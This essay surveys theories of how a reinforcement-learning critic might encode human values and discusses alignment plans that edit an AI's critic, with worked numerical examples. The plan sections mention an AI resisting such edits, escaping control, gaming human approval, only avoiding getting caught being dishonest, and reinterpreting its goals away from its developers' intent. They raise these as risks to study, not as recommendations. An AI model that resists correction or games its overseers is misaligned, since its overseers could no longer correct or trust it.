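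A researcher could test Herd's view of daydreams by recording dopamine neurons in a patient who already has electrodes in place. The patient would first imagine a cherished outcome they had no prospect of getting, then discover a workable plan to get it. If Herd is right, the neurons should respond clearly to the plan and much more weakly to the daydream. Equally strong responses would support the commenter's view if the patient had long experience of fruitless daydreaming.

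### Drives that change the score

In Byrnes's view, fixed drives continue to influence choices directly as well as supplying reward. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), he estimates that more than 90% of the brain learns from scratch, including the amygdala, which Herd places in the critic. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarizes his theory as holding that the rest of the brain is mostly hardwired and sets the goals and reward signals for the part that learns.

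In Byrnes's account of planning, the learned part of the brain first makes many separate assessments of a plan, such as how much food or salt it would provide. The hypothalamus and brainstem then combine these into a single score, using weights that depend on the state of the body. For example, a plan to eat a salty cracker might get 0.9 for salt. If the body is short of salt and the weight is +5, this adds 4.5 to the plan's score. If the body later has too much salt and the weight becomes −2, it subtracts 1.8 instead, without any new learning.

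An ordinary critic could also learn that salt is good when the body lacks it, but only by trial and error both with and without a salt deficiency. Byrnes cites the behavior of salt-starved rats as evidence that animals can skip this step. The learned assessments resemble Herd's critic, but Byrnes places part of the preference for the cracker in hardwired circuits.

How far this extends beyond food is uncertain. If loneliness changed how much a person cared about an abstract ideal before they had any new experience of that ideal, this would suggest that fixed drives help determine abstract values too. If the change came only after new experiences, learning would be enough to explain it.

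### Choosing without a common scale

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain usually doesn't assign values to options. All the positions discussed so far assume that it does. By "value" they mean the worth of a single item on one scale that applies to everything, from fruit to free time. For example, a thirsty person can choose an orange over a car, and a person who needs to travel can choose the car, without working out what either item is worth.

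People also use shortcuts when a choice is less obvious. Someone looking for an apartment can compare rents first, choose the lowest if it is clearly lower, and consider size only if the rents are close. Such rules can lead a person to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is impossible if each option has a fixed score. Bees choose a nest without fully scoring the sites. Sites differ in about 20 ways, but each scout checks only three or four, and the swarm decides as scouts compete to win support for different sites.

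Hayden and Niv are discussing the worth of one item, which corresponds to reward in RL, whereas Herd is discussing the value that a critic estimates. They accept that the brain may have an actor and a critic, but stress that a trained actor needn't preserve the worth of its options. For example, if four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor's final weights may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The actor has learned to take the third action, but its weights don't reflect that the fourth was equally good.

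Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues that bears on Herd's claim. People learned which of two options won rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing option, they tended to choose the punishing one.

An actor trained by a critic would make this mistake. Suppose one pair of options wins a point 75% and 25% of the time, and another pair loses a point 25% and 75% of the time. If people try each option equally often, the critic values the rewarding pair at 0.5 and the punishing pair at −0.5. The worse rewarding option is worth 0.25, so its average error is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and the actor learns to avoid it. The better punishing option is worth −0.25, so its average error is −0.25 + 0.5 = +0.25, and the actor learns to favor it. This supports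 Herd's view of how habits form, but it also supports the commenter who raised heroin, because the actor's preference contradicts what the options are worth.

Herd's stronger claim, that the critic scores outcomes at the moment of choice, conflicts with Hayden and Niv's view that such scoring is the exception. They accept that the brain may be able to calculate values when it has to. Neural activity that tracks an animal's preferences doesn't show how often the brain does this, because anything that influences choice, such as attention, will correlate with value.

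Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, in which an animal sees a new combination of two cues that each predict 0.1 milliliters of juice. If its neurons use a common scale, they should respond as they do to a different cue that predicts 0.2 milliliters. The response should also stay the same when the experimenter shifts the animal's preference without changing the amount of juice, such as by repeated exposure. In 2021 they knew of no one who had tested whether the signals add up in this way.

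### Shards

Quintin Pope and Turner developed another alternative, called shard theory. It holds that a person's values are a collection of "shards", influences on decisions that become active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. In time these form a "friendship-shard" that makes the person want to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

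In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that human values let people compare plans, which is close to what Herd's critic does, but also affect which plans people think of in the first place. For example, someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters rescuing her. It doesn't occur to them that an explosion would also get her out.

The host, Daniel Filan, objected that people also tend to think of familiar or easy plans, a tendency that has little to do with values. Pope answered that people call a tendency a value when they endorse it and others approve of it. For example, a person wants to remain kind, but would happily take a pill that made them better at one programming language than another.

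Herd's decision model contains both of Pope's processes, since one component proposes plans and others evaluate them. He can reply, as he did about heroin, that past rewards trained the proposals too. But the critic can't evaluate a plan that never comes to mind, so anyone who examined only the critic would miss some preferences.

One could test this by making something a person likes worthless to them in one setting and then observing them in others. If one critic governs their choices, they should lose interest everywhere as soon as they think about the outcome, whereas if separate shards do, the old preference should survive in the other settings until experience weakens it there. The test would need new settings in which the outcome clearly had the same consequences, because Herd also allows values to depend on context.

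### Concepts from culture

Beren Millidge, a researcher who has worked on neuroscience and machine learning, argued in early 2023 that human values are mainly linguistic concepts. In his view, people learn them from their culture much as they learn the rest of language, by predicting what others will say and do. Innate rewards are strong when someone is hungry or in danger, he argued, but rare in a comfortable life, so people fall back on their culture's idea of what they should do.

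Millidge describes two ways such a concept can affect behavior. The brain can use its world model to predict what a good person would do and then do it, without using a critic. Or the concept can acquire value through its connections to the dopamine system, as in Herd's hypothesis.

In the second case, value can spread between concepts without any reward. Suppose the concept "tradition" activates a feature that the critic gives a weight of 1, and a new policy doesn't activate that feature. After a listener hears politicians mention the two together many times, their representation of the policy activates the "tradition" feature at a strength of 0.4. The policy is now worth 0.4 to them, although the critic's weights haven't changed. Millidge thinks this is how propaganda works, and why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions are correlated.

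One commenter doubted that words were so important, since people can value one meaning of a word and not another, and some struggle to put their values into words. Millidge replied that "linguistic" referred to abstract concepts more generally. Other commenters argued that innate drives such as the desire for status stay active when people are well fed. Millidge agreed, but thought culture determines what brings status, so the same drive leads to very different behavior in different societies.

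Herd commented that his own post had tried to say essentially the same things, and that he liked Millidge's better. He leaned toward Millidge's view that much of the content of adult values is arbitrary, but he wasn't sure how far innate rewards determine it. The two accounts agree on the second route but not on the first, in which a person acts on a value that their critic has never learned. Researchers could test whether the first route exists by teaching people a new norm through language alone and measuring their value signals when they first give something up to follow it. If people followed the norm even though their critic gave it no value, not even as a way to win approval, Herd's account would be missing part of what makes people act on their values.

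## Editing the critic to align an AI

The main practical point of Herd's post is that if a critic governs what an AI pursues, developers could give the AI a goal by changing the critic, without understanding everything else the AI has learned.

### Setting a value by hand

*Human preferences as RL critic values* proposes starting with an AI that has learned much about the world but is still under human control. Developers prompt it to think about the goal they intend, such as human flourishing or helping people get what they want. While that concept is active, they press what Herd calls a "set value to max" button, which strengthens the connections from all active concepts to the critic. From then on, the critic gives high scores to plans the AI expects to serve the goal and, over time, trains new habits to match.

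If the critic head computes a weighted sum, the button could raise each weight in proportion to its feature's activity. Suppose the prompt activates, at strength 1, a feature for people doing well and, at strength 0.5, a feature for conversation, because the AI is reading a message. If the button adds ten times each feature's activity to its weight, the first weight rises by 10 and the second by 5. The AI now values people doing well, but it also adds 5 to the value of any conversation that fully activates the second feature, whatever the conversation is about.

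Developers could reduce this error by evoking the concept in many ways and raising only the weights of features that are active every time. Herd later suggested that they first use interpretability tools, which analyze a network's internal activity, to check that the intended concept is active.

Herd prefers editing the critic to rewarding good behavior and guessing what goals the training has produced. In Byrnes's example of how such a guess could go wrong, people reward an AI whenever they judge it to be honest, so an AI that merely avoids getting caught gets as much reward as an honest one. Editing the critic would make this guess unnecessary. Herd also hoped that the critic's output would show how strongly the AI would pursue whatever it was thinking about in that context.

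The order of the steps matters, because developers can't assign value to a concept the AI hasn't learned yet. In his exchange with the commenter who raised heroin, Herd said the key question is whether one can reprogram the critic once the actor and the world model know enough. He also noted that it isn't easy to keep control of an AI while it acquires that knowledge.

Herd said the method would leave much of the alignment problem unsolved. Developers would still have to decide what to ask for (the outer alignment problem) and find or evoke the right concept inside the network. The AI's values might also shift as it kept learning, perhaps after it had left human control. Herd considered it "terrifyingly dangerous" to let an AI choose its own subgoals, since nothing clearly separates them from final goals, but he expected this ability to make it more capable. He thought people would build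 such highly agentic systems even though doing so was a terrible idea.

### The moon-lover

Byrnes described nearly the same procedure shortly before Herd did. Byrnes called it a plan for "mediocre" alignment because he hoped only for a future much better than the present and had no plan for reaching the best possible one. He didn't know whether it would work.

Herd gives the example of a person whose greatest hero tells them that the moon is wonderful. Suppose this impresses the person so much that they become a devoted fan of the moon. They spend more time looking at it, perhaps collect moon-themed trading cards, and might volunteer for a lunar mission. If a villain threatened to blow up the moon, they would try to stop it. These behaviors all follow from a single increase in the value of thoughts that involve the moon, without being trained one by one.

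Byrnes uses something like a prediction error to explain why a fan of the moon is horrified by a villain's plan to blow it up. To imagine the explosion, the fan thinks first of the moon and then of its absence. If the fan values the moon at 10 and its absence at 0, the change is −10, so the plan feels bad even though it involves thinking about the moon.

As a simplification, he treats the value of a thought as a weighted average of the values of its parts, where the weights depend on what the thinker is attending to. Suppose developers set "human flourishing" to 10 and everything else to 0. If the concept makes up 60% of the thought of curing a disease, that thought is worth

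0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

A video of someone saying "human flourishing" also involves the concept. If the concept makes up 30% of the AI's thought of the video, the video is worth 3, although it does nobody any good. An AI choosing between a certain cure and the video would still choose the cure. But if the AI estimated that the cure had only a 40% chance of success and counted failure as 0, the cure would be worth 2.4, and the AI would choose the video.

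Developers could make a worse mistake if they look for the concept by recording which units are active while the AI watches a video of someone saying the words. They might then raise the value of "a person saying these words in a video" and leave the value of flourishing itself at 0. Byrnes suggests studying when the units are active and what they connect to before making the edit. He adds that the AI has to understand that videos aren't real. That might require some training with a robot body, which would put a careful developer at a commercial disadvantage.

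This difficulty influenced his choice of goal. An AI can encounter the idea of human flourishing in films and conversations, so developers have some chance of finding it. To find the concept "I am being helpful", they would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and they couldn't tell that from its actions alone.

Byrnes thinks the AI wouldn't simply alter itself to believe that everyone was flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its current values. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't want to be fooled into thinking that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon.

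### Keeping the edit in place

The edit has to come after the AI understands the concept but before it is able and willing to resist. Byrnes hoped for a long gap between the two. Developers might lengthen that gap by confining the AI, or by having it learn passively at first, from prediction alone.

Ordinary learning may undo the edit. Suppose developers raise the value of flourishing from 1 to 10, but the AI's reward when people flourish remains 1. The next time people flourish, the error is 1 − 10 = −9, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the value drops to 9.1. After 22 repetitions, nine-tenths of the increase is gone. Byrnes therefore proposed switching off the critic's learning after the edit or, more realistically, blocking any update that would weaken the new desire or let another desire become as strong.

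Switching learning off completely could make the AI incompetent. If everything except flourishing has a value of 0, then recharging its battery also has a value of 0. An AI that could foresee all the consequences would recharge anyway, but a real one can't reason through every step, so useful steps need some value of their own. Temporal-difference learning can provide that value. If recharging always came one step before an outcome worth 10, its value would approach 9 with a discount factor of 0.9.

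This is a numerical example of Herd's problem of subgoals. The subgoal's value stays slightly below the goal's, as Byrnes expects, but nothing in the critic records which of the two the developers intended. Byrnes conceded that an AI reflecting on what it cares about might settle on the subgoal.

Herd became more pessimistic about the plan between 2023 and 2025, mainly because concepts change as a learner finds out more. The things that people associate with human flourishing mostly occur together today, but new technology could separate them. For example, an AI that valued *human* flourishing might try to stop people from turning themselves into something no longer quite human, even if the change would make them better off.

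Byrnes argues that people underestimate this danger. People judge whether a strange future would count as flourishing by consulting their own moral reactions, so the concept seems to extend naturally to the new case. An AI without human social instincts has only the associations it has learned. One commenter objected that existing language models already extend human moral judgments to new situations rather well. Byrnes thinks such situations are seldom really new, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Good answers also show only that a model can predict human judgments, while the plan requires a critic that uses them to score the AI's own options.

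A critic that keeps learning would fit its values more and more closely to the reward signal, including the signal's mistakes. If human approval were part of the reward, for example, the AI might learn to force people to approve. So developers have to choose between letting the critic's values drift toward a flawed reward and stopping its learning, which leaves those values attached to a concept whose meaning may change.

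In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes compares this type of plan with giving an AI a reward function modeled on human social instincts. He thinks both have severe, possibly unsolvable problems. He worries mainly that editing desires clashes with continuous learning and changing concepts. It also unnerves him that the resulting AI would have motives unlike those of any agent that has ever existed. Human social instincts have at least produced some people who are kind and wise, but perhaps only because humans live among others of similar power and think at the same speed. Byrnes had no better idea than these two, and planned to keep working on both in 2026.

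### From critics to written instructions

Herd was more hopeful, and late in 2023 he named Byrnes's plan as one of the two most promising he knew, since it would take few resources to apply and he had found no convincing argument that it would fail. In January 2024 he described it as an example of a general approach, "goals selected from learned knowledge", in which developers let an AI learn concepts by whatever method works best, then choose one of those concepts as its goal.

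Herd compares this to teaching an alien what kindness means. A teacher could show it many examples of people helping each other, but the alien might conclude that the lesson was about charity, and that charity is bad. A teacher who could read the alien's mind could wait until it thought of kindness and signal "that!" Parents can't do this with children. Editing a critic would set a value directly, whereas a parent who tells a child that hitting is bad only suggests a goal, and the child's own brain determines how much it matters.

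The approach covers two other plans. Alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed finding where a network represents the target of its internal search and pointing it at a concept that people choose. In the last plan, developers build agents from language models and state the goal in ordinary language. Herd began writing about such agents in April 2023, a month after his post on the critic. On his profile page, Herd now favors making instruction-following an AI's central goal and using little or no RL for alignment. He thinks this can probably work until the agents are about as competent and independent as a person, and that it becomes much riskier after that.

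A written goal tells the agent what to pursue, but the system has no separate part, like an edited critic, that makes the agent value that goal. Herd discussed this weakness in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (September 2025), where he imagines a capable and well-behaved agent that finishes a subtask and asks what it was for. The answer is the user's request. The agent may then ask why it follows users' requests at all, and its training might not supply a clear answer. It could conclude that its real goal is something its developers never intended.

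People also question their goals, but Herd argues that a kind ten-year-old is unlikely to reason their way to cruelty by twenty, because the brain mechanisms behind empathy and social reward keep working. Citing his 2023 post, he writes that the mechanisms by which values govern human decisions are "simply absent in LLMs and existing agents". He thinks that what people call a language model's values are a kind of habit, which leaves the model freer than a person to reinterpret its goals.

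In February 2026 Herd discussed a different use for value-like signals in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*. Metacognitive skills help people manage their own thinking, for example by stopping to check a conclusion. Herd explained that the brain learns when to stop partly through the NoGo pathway, which can block thoughts as well as movements. A language model with similar skills might notice that cheating on a software test went against most of its training. It might also refuse to store a memory that would change its goals.

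This would protect a system's existing goals, whatever they were. Herd acknowledges that it wouldn't create good ones, and that a misaligned system would become more consistently misaligned. But the skills need less new machinery than an editable critic, since language models already contain some of the necessary signals. Herd cites work in which simple classifiers predicted from a model's internal activity whether its reasoning was correct.

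### Critics in language-model training

In 2023 Herd wasn't sure whether ChatGPT used a critic. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL method that trains a critic alongside the model, for early versions of ChatGPT.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, doesn't use a critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average reward replaces the critic's estimate. If one of four answers is right, the average is 0.25, so the right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong answer is 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and uses the results to train the model.

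Even when developers train a model with PPO, they normally leave the critic out of the finished model. Editing the critic during training could change which habits the model learns, but editing it afterwards would do nothing because the finished model has no critic scoring its plans.

Something like a critic could still exist inside the language model. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to estimate from one layer's activity whether a model would answer correctly. The probe learned from temporal-difference errors, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers then removed the inputs the probe weighted least. Its predictions hardly worsened when fewer than 1% of the layer's units remained, and the researchers named these units "value neurons".

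The value neurons' predictions were only moderately good. Before a model had begun its answer, they averaged 0.67 across four models and two tests, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The length of the question alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it did better than the value neurons. The models' stated confidence scored 0.52. At the end of an answer, the value neurons mostly scored above 0.8.

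To test whether these units affect the model's performance, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the units in a single layer to zero and gave the model a set of mathematics problems. The intact model solved 75.2% of them, and the table shows the percentage solved after each change. "Next-word units" are those that mattered most to a similar probe trained to predict the next word. Wanda is an existing method for ranking the importance of parts of a network.

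| Units set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0 | 13.6 | 29.4 | 1.2 | 20.3 |
| Random units | 77.0 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 74.6 |
| Next-word units | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 75.2 | 76.4 |
| Units ranked highest by Wanda | 74.8 | 48.2 | 67.0 | 73.4 | 65.8 |

The researchers also compared reasoning with factual recall, in layer 2 only. Without the value neurons, the model's score on simpler mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 52.8%. Its score on one test of factual recall rose from 42.6% to 46.2%, and its score on the other fell from 27.2% to 24.2%.

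So the units matter for reasoning, but this doesn't prove that the model uses them to estimate value. Reasoning takes many steps, so almost any serious disruption might harm it more than it harms the recall of a single fact. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. A probe trained on a different set of answers might pick out other units, and some of the chosen units may matter because their activity is unusually large. The study included no models with more than 32 billion parameters and no open-ended tasks where success is hard to measure.

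The value neurons seem to form before RL training. Xu and colleagues compared a model from before RL training with two versions trained by different RL methods. They measured overlap as the number of value neurons two models shared divided by the number found in either. The original model's overlap with each trained version was between 0.28 and 0.29, compared with 0.005 for units chosen at random. A language model may therefore learn to represent its chances of success without anyone training a critic.

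Another of their experiments comes closer to Herd's idea. They trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph of an answer had changed the chance of success. The model then wrote four candidates for each next step, and their program kept the one the probe scored highest. Accuracy averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random. Because all four candidates start from the same point, the one with the largest predicted improvement also has the highest predicted value. The probe was therefore scoring options before the system committed to one, as Herd's critic would. But the researchers had added both the probe and the selection step to the model.

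The probes also estimate something much narrower than what Herd wants to edit. A model might have a 90% chance of solving a chemistry problem about a medicine and a 90% chance of solving one about a poison. Its value neurons would then indicate the same value for both, regardless of whether it would rather heal people or harm them. Strengthening these neurons might make the model act as if it were more likely to succeed, but there is no reason to expect it to acquire a new goal. Xu and colleagues leave steering the neurons and measuring how the model's performance changes to future work.
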